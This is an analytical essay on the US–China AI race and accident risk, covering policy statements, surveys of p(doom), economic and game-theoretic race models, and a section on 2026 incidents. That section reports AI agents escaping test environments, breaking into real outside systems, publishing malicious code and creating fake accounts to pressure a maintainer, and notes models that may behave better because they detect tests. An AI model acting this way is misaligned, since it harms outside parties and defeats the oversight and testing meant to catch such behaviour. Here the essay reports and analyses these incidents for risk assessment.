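The twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission unanimously approved its 2024 report, which listed a new Manhattan Project first among its ten key recommendations. The programme would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts. It would also give the things they need a "DX" rating, which the Pentagon uses to give its most urgent projects priority for supplies.

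The commissioners describe AGI as at least as good as people in every kind of thinking, and able to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". They don't raise the obvious question of how anyone would control such a system, either in the recommendation or in their summary of technological competition with China. Accidents are also absent from the key findings of the full chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Those findings cover chips, computing power, models and data, and the commissioners conclude that the United States leads in most of them.

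The commissioners do care about safety elsewhere. In their next chapter, on unsafe Chinese consumer goods, they warn that defective batteries and medical products could kill people. The commission's mandate probably explains part of this difference. Congress set it up to study what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security, so its members look for dangers that come from China. An American AI that went wrong in an American data centre would fall outside that mandate, although the programme they recommend could produce such an AI.

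### Admitting the danger and racing anyway

In February 2025, an Axios reporter asked two commissioners about loss of control. Michael Kuiken, who says he put the AGI proposal to his colleagues, replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He conceded that "there are definitely risks along the way" and said people would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, the other commissioner, said he would worry more if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

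Kuiken's first answer is about who should own AGI. It would settle the matter only if someone were certain to control the system, which was what the reporter had asked about. His preference for American democracy is also compatible with a modest e, such as the 0.33 in the first row of the earlier table on dictatorship. If racing raises the chance of winning from 60% to 90%, someone with that view should accept an accident risk of up to about 15%. Kuiken did not indicate his own limit.

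The White House's plan of July 2025 also puts winning first. In its foreword, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further and called winning the race "non-negotiable". Taken literally, that would mean no accident risk, however large, could justify coming second.

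The measures in *America's AI Action Plan* are less absolute than the slogans. Its headings include investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and a system for evaluating AI. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and robustness means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. AGORA, a database of AI policies, also lists biosecurity and assessments of national security risks in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan*. The government evidently thought that control could fail, since it would otherwise have had little reason to pay for breakthroughs in control.

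The same list of headings begins with "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". A rule that makes a company wait for test results delays it, but funding research on control need not delay anyone, so supporters of racing can accept such funding without giving up any speed. That is sensible if research alone will make AI safe enough, but the headings include no estimate of whether it will.

Trump's tone softened later in 2026. At the end of September, he persuaded the leading AI companies to sign a voluntary safety accord, while vowing not to "stifle" the technology (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful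 management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

Johnson had set much the same condition in September, when he wanted guardrails that would not make the country lose its advantage. Neither man made clear whether he meant accidents or misuse. Their condition also makes the amount of safety work depend on the size of the lead. If China were only a month behind, they could accept very little delay, even if the chance of an accident were high.

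Amodei is much more explicit about the danger. One part of *The Adolescence of Technology* is about AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, and he writes that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He complains that enthusiasm about AI's opportunities now drives political decisions. He also warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about the risks. He declines to give odds and says that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

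In January he wanted limited rules, designed to do as little collateral damage as possible. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be necessary, but that it should wait for better evidence of imminent and concrete danger. He called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and he could not see how to convince them to stop.

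Amodei argues that democracies can't remove the risk of an accident by stopping, because their rivals would then run it instead. He doesn't argue, as Kuiken does, that an American victory is worth that risk. He could think the danger very large and still reject a halt. Evidence that China would agree to stop would undermine his case in a way it wouldn't undermine Kuiken's.

A reader of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay, asked what evidence could make China stop and how Amodei could find it. The reader cited *AI 2027*, a scenario about runaway AI progress in which the second generation of AI agents is mostly aligned and the third is not. Nobody in the scenario can get evidence of misalignment without first building the third generation. If reality is similar, governments that wait for strong evidence won't act until somebody has built a dangerous system. Amodei's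 caution about regulation is reasonable when the risks are speculative, but it works best if milder warning signs appear first.

In September he called for a slower pace, but said the United States should slow down only as far as it could without China catching up. On this view, caution depends on having a lead over China. Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in 2024.

### Using the danger as a reason to lead

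Aschenbrenner, who had spent a year working on alignment at OpenAI, treats accidents more seriously than any other advocate of racing in the table. The companies' main alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate what a model does and training strengthens the behaviour they rated well. He expects this to fail once people can no longer judge the work. For example, if a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater could not tell whether the code contained a backdoor.

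Training could reward the wrong behaviour. Aschenbrenner imagines developers teaching an AI by trial and error to run a business and make money. The AI may learn to lie, commit fraud and seek power because those strategies often work. The developers would want to add limits such as "don't break the law", but they could not reliably penalise violations they could not recognise.

He is most frightened by the speed of AI progress. He thinks AI could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year once AI systems do the research. Developers normally learn from small failures, but at that speed the first serious failure might already be a catastrophe. His examples of failures range from an AI agent committing fraud or a drone swarm exceeding its orders to something like "a robot rebellion". He expects AI to be running much of the military by then, because any country that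 refused to allow this would be at the mercy of those that did.

Yet he never puts a probability on any of this. The closest he comes is saying that his "default plan" has a "pretty reasonable shot" of mostly working for the first somewhat superhuman systems. Under this plan, developers would use improved versions of today's methods to align those systems, then use millions of copies of them to work out how to align far more capable successors. He is much less confident about the second step. In a footnote he admits that muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan", given the stakes.

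He is more specific about what losing could mean. In the Gulf War of 1991, he writes, a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let the leading side destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used. The comparison illustrates defeat, but it doesn't show whether defeat is more likely than an accident, or worse. He calls misaligned superintelligence "probably not the biggest AI risk" and worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, major wars and permanent dictatorship.

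Unlike Kuiken or the White House, Aschenbrenner adapts his plan to the danger. He wants companies to cut their most capable systems off from outside networks. He thinks they might need as much computing power to monitor AI systems as to run them, and that they should commit a large share of their computing power to alignment research if necessary. He also wants governments and companies to be ready to delay for perhaps six months in the middle of the process. But he opposes a general pause, and he thinks a safety treaty with China is "fanciful" in the early phase, because either side could cheat and gain a decisive advantage within months.

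A large lead is his main protection against accidents as well as against China, because it provides the time for all this caution. If the United States were only two months ahead of China, he writes, it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly keep racing anyway. With a two-year lead it could wait, and once it had clearly won, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

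Racing may reduce the accident risk if a longer lead makes an accident less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 40% if the leader is two months ahead and 10% if it is two years ahead. If racing extends the United States' lead from two months to two years, even someone who does not care which country wins should want it to race. But if China speeds up as well and the lead stays at two months, the risk stays at 40% or rises as both sides hurry, and this becomes an argument against racing.

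His own account gives several reasons to doubt that the long lead will appear. In 2024 he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their key methods or the finished models. China could also catch up by building power plants and data centres faster, since in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. He also expected "tremendous" incentives for a first strike as one side approached superintelligence, and a two-year lead would not remove that danger.

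The leader would also have to use its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. And if a few months can decide who dominates the world, a government that is six months ahead has a strong motive not to give up any of that lead. He can reply that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be well ahead. This reply works only while the lead is long, so it supports guarding secrets and staying ahead more clearly than it supports going as fast as possible.

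### What talk of a race does

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race can encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to look for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. If they are right, a politician who says that the country must win may raise the risk of accidents even without mentioning them.

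In July 2023, Andreessen said that his conversations about AI policy in Washington "go very differently" once someone mentions China (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). This is only one lobbyist's impression, but it fits the interview with Kuiken, in which the answer to a question about control turned to China within a sentence.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that Aschenbrenner's story helps to bring about the dangerous contest he presents as a forecast. The essay borrows an idea from Nathan Sears, who wrote in 2023 about why governments failed to do enough about threats to human survival in the twentieth century. Sears argued that leaders tended to treat such threats as dangers to their own nation, to be met with military force and deterrence, rather than as dangers to humanity as a whole.

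An AI accident that could kill everyone would be equally dangerous no matter whose laboratory it started in. Judging the danger by country makes a foreign laboratory look threatening and a domestic one look like protection, even if both are building the same system with the same faults.

Mixing the two views may also make warnings about accidents harder to believe abroad. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The News International that Chinese state media had accused Amodei of following a "cold war playbook". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that China had become reluctant to discuss safety or chip exports separately, because Americans had linked them. This is a particular problem for people who use accidents as a reason to lead, because they ask China to take the danger seriously and, often in the same essay, propose to deny it chips.

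None of this shows that race talk is enough to start a race. More than two years after Aschenbrenner's forecast, Rendall and colleagues still did not think China was racing to superintelligence. Chinese laboratories' recent interest in self-improving AI may be a reaction to what American companies have built rather than to what American writers have said. One way to test this would be to check whether Chinese policy shifts more after American speeches or after American model releases.

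## How likely and how severe accidents are thought to be

Most racing arguments leave out the accident risk, a, but researchers, forecasters and people at AI companies have published many estimates of it, ranging from far below 1% to 99.99%. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and some comes from people estimating different things. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Some estimates cover only the next few years, while others have no end date.

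### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figure comes from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

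That question covers more than accidents, since it would also count a terrorist killing everyone with a virus designed by AI. AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, which would be an extreme accident, and their median answer was 10%. An outcome can't be less likely than one way of reaching it, so the effect of the wording was probably about as large as the estimates themselves.

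Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who were worried may have been keener to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey as stronger than most of its kind and contrasts it with a larger one that had a response rate of 4%. Self-selection can still affect the results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the average answer before the event was 50.5%.

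AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024, according to Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, but writers in 2026 still mostly cite the older survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. A person could hold that opinion about policy whether they put the risk at 2% or at 50%.

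*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, received replies from about a tenth of the 1,090 people its author emailed. The respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about the standard safety arguments. This may be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because people who already find them persuasive are the ones who study them.

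### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026, but not the number of people in each group. The institute defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

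If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI by then matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 1% and 10%. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one.

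The difference between 2% and 10% compares a world with very powerful AI to a world without it, so it does not measure how much risk racing adds. A country that slowed down might still reach the same AI a few years later. The institute did not ask how the risk would differ between reaching it in a hurry and reaching it carefully, which is the comparison needed to assess the argument for racing.

Smaller accidents look much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

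In another 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they thought each risk would be over five years. Scribner reports that they gave catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance by 2030 if companies carry on as they are, more than twenty times the 1% above. However, the study's scale also had to cover harms such as voter suppression, so "catastrophic" need not mean hundreds of millions of deaths.

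### Estimates from people who build AI

Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He explained that Anthropic is trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to ..." (quoted by Smith). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

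Some researchers give higher estimates. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, as putting the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI as reportedly putting it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%.

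*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei has put the odds of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. His estimate could include misuse and outcomes short of extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's figure. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, says 10–20% but adds that anybody who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

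Many insiders warn of the risk without estimating its probability. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

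These people are worth listening to because they know the systems better than outsiders do, but they may be unrepresentative. People who fear AI are drawn to safety jobs, and critics suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon claims that the bias is toward understatement, and that executives tone down their fears in public to sound sensible.

### Very low estimates and no estimates

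Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, agrees that any figure is a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He has argued for years that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. This method works well if early failures are small and engineers have time to fix them, so LeCun's low estimate depends partly on AI progress being slow enough.

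The mathematician Klainerman questions the assumption that AI progress will keep accelerating on its own. AI programs can already improve code, including code for AI agents, but he writes that such results "do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". He is right, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Amodei's report that AI now speeds up the building of its successors makes the acceleration more plausible but doesn't show how far it will go.

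Some researchers object to the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, complained that the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. A researcher who answers 5% without a mechanism in mind may be expressing little more than unease.

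There is also no track record to check these estimates against. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but nobody has built a superintelligence. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who takes the danger seriously, argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where self-improving AI is likely to lead.

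These are strong reasons not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement. But the risk is still part of the decision, even if no one puts a number on it. A government that races acts as though a is below the limit its own values imply, whether or not it has worked out that limit.

### The 75% and 40% figures

The highest figures that later models of the race use come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its August 2026 proposal for American regulation, *How to pace the US frontier*, includes a worked example that covers the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. The example assumes that this period lasts 18 months if companies work at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time.

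In the example, the risk falls to about 40% if the government caps it. Outside assessors would have the same access to each company as its employees, and would estimate how dangerous the company's next plans were. A company over the limit would have to make a better "safety case", an argument that its plans are safe enough. To do so, it might use a less efficient but safer design, withdraw a model caught misbehaving, or wait.

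The group puts the resulting average at roughly 1% per company per month. This is a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a month if none has happened yet. For three companies, the combined risk is about 3% a month, which gives a cumulative risk of 40% after around 17 months. A 75% risk over 18 months equals about 7.4% a month. The AI Futures Project calls its own limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

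The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. The economist Li Gan uses them in a model of competing companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), and describes them as judgments rather than estimates of the actual risk. Gan also tries a milder case, with a 25% risk at full speed and 10% under the same kind of regulation.

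Whether racing seems justified can depend on which of these figures is used. The next table again assumes that racing raises a country's chance of winning from 60% to 90%. Its first row uses invented figures for someone who thinks the danger is tiny.

| Accident risk with restraint | Accident risk with racing | Racing is better only if e is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | about 0.002 |
| 10% | 25% | about 0.53 |
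| 40% | 75% | about 1.6 |

In the first row, the slightest preference for an American victory is enough to justify racing. In the last row, racing is justified only if the rival's victory would be much worse than the accident, an irreversible AI takeover. Even the last row overstates the case for racing, because the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could reduce the risk to 40% and still stay ahead of China.

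### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the European Union's AI regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Amodei, who links to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

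Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists other cases from that summer. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, and they got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. It also had to pause training and cancel a release, which Parrack thinks delayed the company by weeks to months.

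Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake made this false. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. In its review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

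In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

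The institute then replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. This is worse than a misunderstanding, because a model that didn't know it was doing harm might stop once somebody told it.

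Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but their responses more often stated that the model was being tested. The drop in attacks may reflect better behavior or a better ability to detect tests. The original test was also unusual because the model had internet access and its usual safeguards against hacking were turned off.

### Why these incidents don't settle the odds

The incidents are evidence that an AI can pursue a goal in ways its makers didn't intend. They provide less evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also require a system capable of enormous damage and a failure by people to stop it in time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out before the summer's incidents, the systems of the time were not capable of causing a loss of control.

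A run of harmless incidents proves little about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there have been 100 separate incidents, each equally likely to turn into a catastrophe, and none has. The chance per incident might be zero. But if it were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through all 100 without a catastrophe, so the record can't comfortably rule out 3%. If there were another 100 incidents in the next year, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere between zero and 95%.

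The real uncertainty is even greater because the incidents aren't equally dangerous. Next year's agents will be more capable than this year's and may have the same faults, but companies also learn from what goes wrong. It is reasonable to see the incidents of summer 2026 as a warning if one expects capabilities to grow faster than precautions, or as the ordinary way engineers find faults if one expects the reverse.

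### Local accidents and shared ones

The probability of an accident means little without its severity. In the institute's forecasts, a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people comes to 31 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of losing a tenth of the world's population comes to about 8 million.

It also matters who an accident harms. If an American company's AI destroyed only that company's data centres, the United States would bear the loss and China might win the race as a result. Even a government that cared only about winning would have reason to avoid that. The harm in 2026 fell partly on OpenAI and partly on outsiders such as Hugging Face and the Australian agencies. The internet-wide takeover that Amodei fears would hurt businesses in every country, including those that build no AI.

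Extinction is the most extreme shared accident, and the one for which giving both sides a value of 0 makes most sense. An irreversible loss of control is harder to score. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project discusses when a takeover should count as having happened. One possible threshold is the death of more than a billion people, and another is when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre. Governments might still be able to act when the executive loses that ability, but perhaps not once more than a billion people have died.

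A person can believe that an accident is likely but would cause a modest loss, or that it is very unlikely but would cause the loss of everything. These beliefs may lead to the same decision but call for different precautions. Backups and liability payments, for instance, help after a power cut but are useless after extinction.

### How much risk the benefits might justify

Faster AI could also bring cures and wealth sooner, and these benefits don't depend on beating anyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for these benefits. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society has to choose how many years to use it before stopping.

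People should accept another year of risk as long as 10% more consumption adds more to their welfare than a 1% chance of losing everything takes away. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts with this ratio at about six. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

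| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

In Jones's model, when γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and people accept a one in three chance that everyone dies. When γ = 2, they stop using AI within five years. Jones also finds that people should accept far more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

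In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die anyway. Suppose people have about 40 years left on average and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. Building it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%.

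Bostrom's argument compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it doesn't settle whether to wait. A little under 1% of the world's population dies each year, so on Bostrom's terms a year's delay means that roughly that share of the people who could have benefited die first. If the chance of a good outcome is 25%, as in the AI Futures Project's full-speed case, a one-year delay is worthwhile once it raises that chance to about 25.2%. In the group's example, the chance rises to 60%. An 80-year-old would need a larger increase than a child would to favour waiting, and some delays wouldn't improve the chance at all. For many cases, Bostrom advises moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

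Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

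## Why competitors cut safety when the race is close

The accident risk, a, depends partly on how much care developers take, and competition limits how much they can take. Since 2013, researchers have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In the simplest models, each developer sets its level of safety only once.

### How much safety a lead can buy

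Armstrong and colleagues give each team a capability, representing its skill and resources, and let it choose a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Only the winner's precautions then affect the risk of disaster. A winner that chose s = 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. As before, a team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

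A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so both are measured in the same units. A team with a capability lead of 0.2 can therefore adopt a fifth of full safety and still tie with a rival that takes no precautions.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below s − D. The follower then wins, and its expected payoff is its chance of avoiding a disaster, which is almost s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because a safe win by the leader is worth 1 − e to it. Overtaking is better when s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which means s is greater than D/e.

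A leader that chose more safety than D/e would therefore lose to a less careful rival. If it chose less, it would take extra risk for nothing. The leader's safety is:

**min(1, D/e)**

The accident risk is 1 minus this figure. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Accident risk | Expected payoff for the leader | Expected payoff for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
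| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |

The more capable team wins in every row, so cutting safety doesn't change who wins. At e = 0.5, if both teams had chosen total safety, the leader would still have won, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would have received 0.5 instead of 0.2. Both would gain from an agreement to be careful, but without one the follower could cut safety and win. At e = 1, the follower gets nothing whether or not both teams are careful, so it has no reason to agree.

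### What fear of the rival does to safety

A high e makes the case for racing look stronger, but it also leads competitors to cut safety more. In the earlier example, where racing raised a country's chance of winning from 60% to 90%, the country could justify an accident risk of up to about 8% at e = 0.1, 20% at e = 0.5 and 37% at e = 1. With a lead of 0.2, Armstrong and colleagues' model gives accident risks of 0%, 60% and 80% for the same values of e. Racing would therefore be justified only at e = 0.1, where it matters least who wins. The two examples are separate and invented, so comparing them doesn't predict real risks.

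Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but the derivation above uses only the follower's. The follower's desire to avoid losing limits how much care the leader can take. If the United States is ahead, the more China fears an American victory, the less care American developers can take while staying ahead, however calm Americans are about a Chinese victory. Threatening language from the leader could therefore make the leader's own AI more dangerous.

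A larger lead or a lower e would help, since the leader doesn't need to cut safety at all once D is at least as large as e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied a pledge by AI companies to donate much of any enormous profit from AI. A company that expects to benefit from the winner's donations has less to fear from losing. Suppose that e is 0.5 and that companies value the donations as highly as their own profits. A pledge to donate 60% then reduces the effective e to 0.2, so a leader ahead by 0.2 doesn't need to cut safety at all.

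Losers have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Military superiority is harder to share than profits, so a similar pledge between governments might lower e much less.

### More teams and more knowledge of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equal and take no precautions. The table gives the average accident risk from their formulas.

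| µ | Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When µ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk, whatever the teams know. But when µ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

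In the model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know how capable they are. Such a team can't tell whether it needs to cut safety, so it is reluctant to do so. Whether teams should know each other's capabilities is less obvious. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, and it then wins only if every other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams take large risks if they are close together. Making capabilities public is therefore more dangerous than keeping them private in the last row of the table, but safer in the first.

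Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and keeping capabilities secret when skill matters a lot or enmity is high. They admit that secrecy can hinder trust. It would also make a safety agreement harder to check.

### When luck affects who wins

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. This assumption explains some of the most extreme results. If two teams are equal, for example, either can guarantee victory with the slightest cut in safety, so both end up with no safety at all unless e is 0.

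*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the race. A parameter called decisiveness controls how reliably the better performer wins. A state whose score is ahead by 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 88% of the time when it is 10. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety increases a state's accident risk but only slightly improves its chance of winning, so the state has little reason to do it.

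Luck also changes how openness affects safety. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, openness was safer because states that could see they were far behind competed less hard. Without that knowledge, a state may take risks to catch up with a rival it has overestimated, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s.

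Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher near the end. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk by making states believe that small advantages will decide the race. If they are right, publishing AI capabilities may be helpful while progress is uncertain and dangerous once the finish looks close. Nobody has measured decisiveness for advanced AI, so it is hard to tell when publishing would go from helpful to dangerous.

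In their model, the loser can also cause accidents. This is more realistic for AI, since the incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before anyone had won a race to superintelligence. Both states then choose less safety on average. A state's caution slows only itself, but how much safer that caution makes it depends partly on what its rival does. In a model of competing companies, Gan separates two similar pressures: the harm that one company's risk does to others, and the contest for first place.

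Another result from Emery-Xu and colleagues is relevant to the claim that democracies would build AI more carefully. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy still chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. An American developer might therefore be more careful than a Chinese one but less careful than it would have been without the race. Evidence that American companies are more careful today would not show how careful they would be in a close race.

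### When falling behind is worse than a tie

The closest race isn't always the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that learn about a risky technology over time, and each decides whether to use it now or wait until it understands it better. In the model, a country that knows more can reach the same level of performance more safely.

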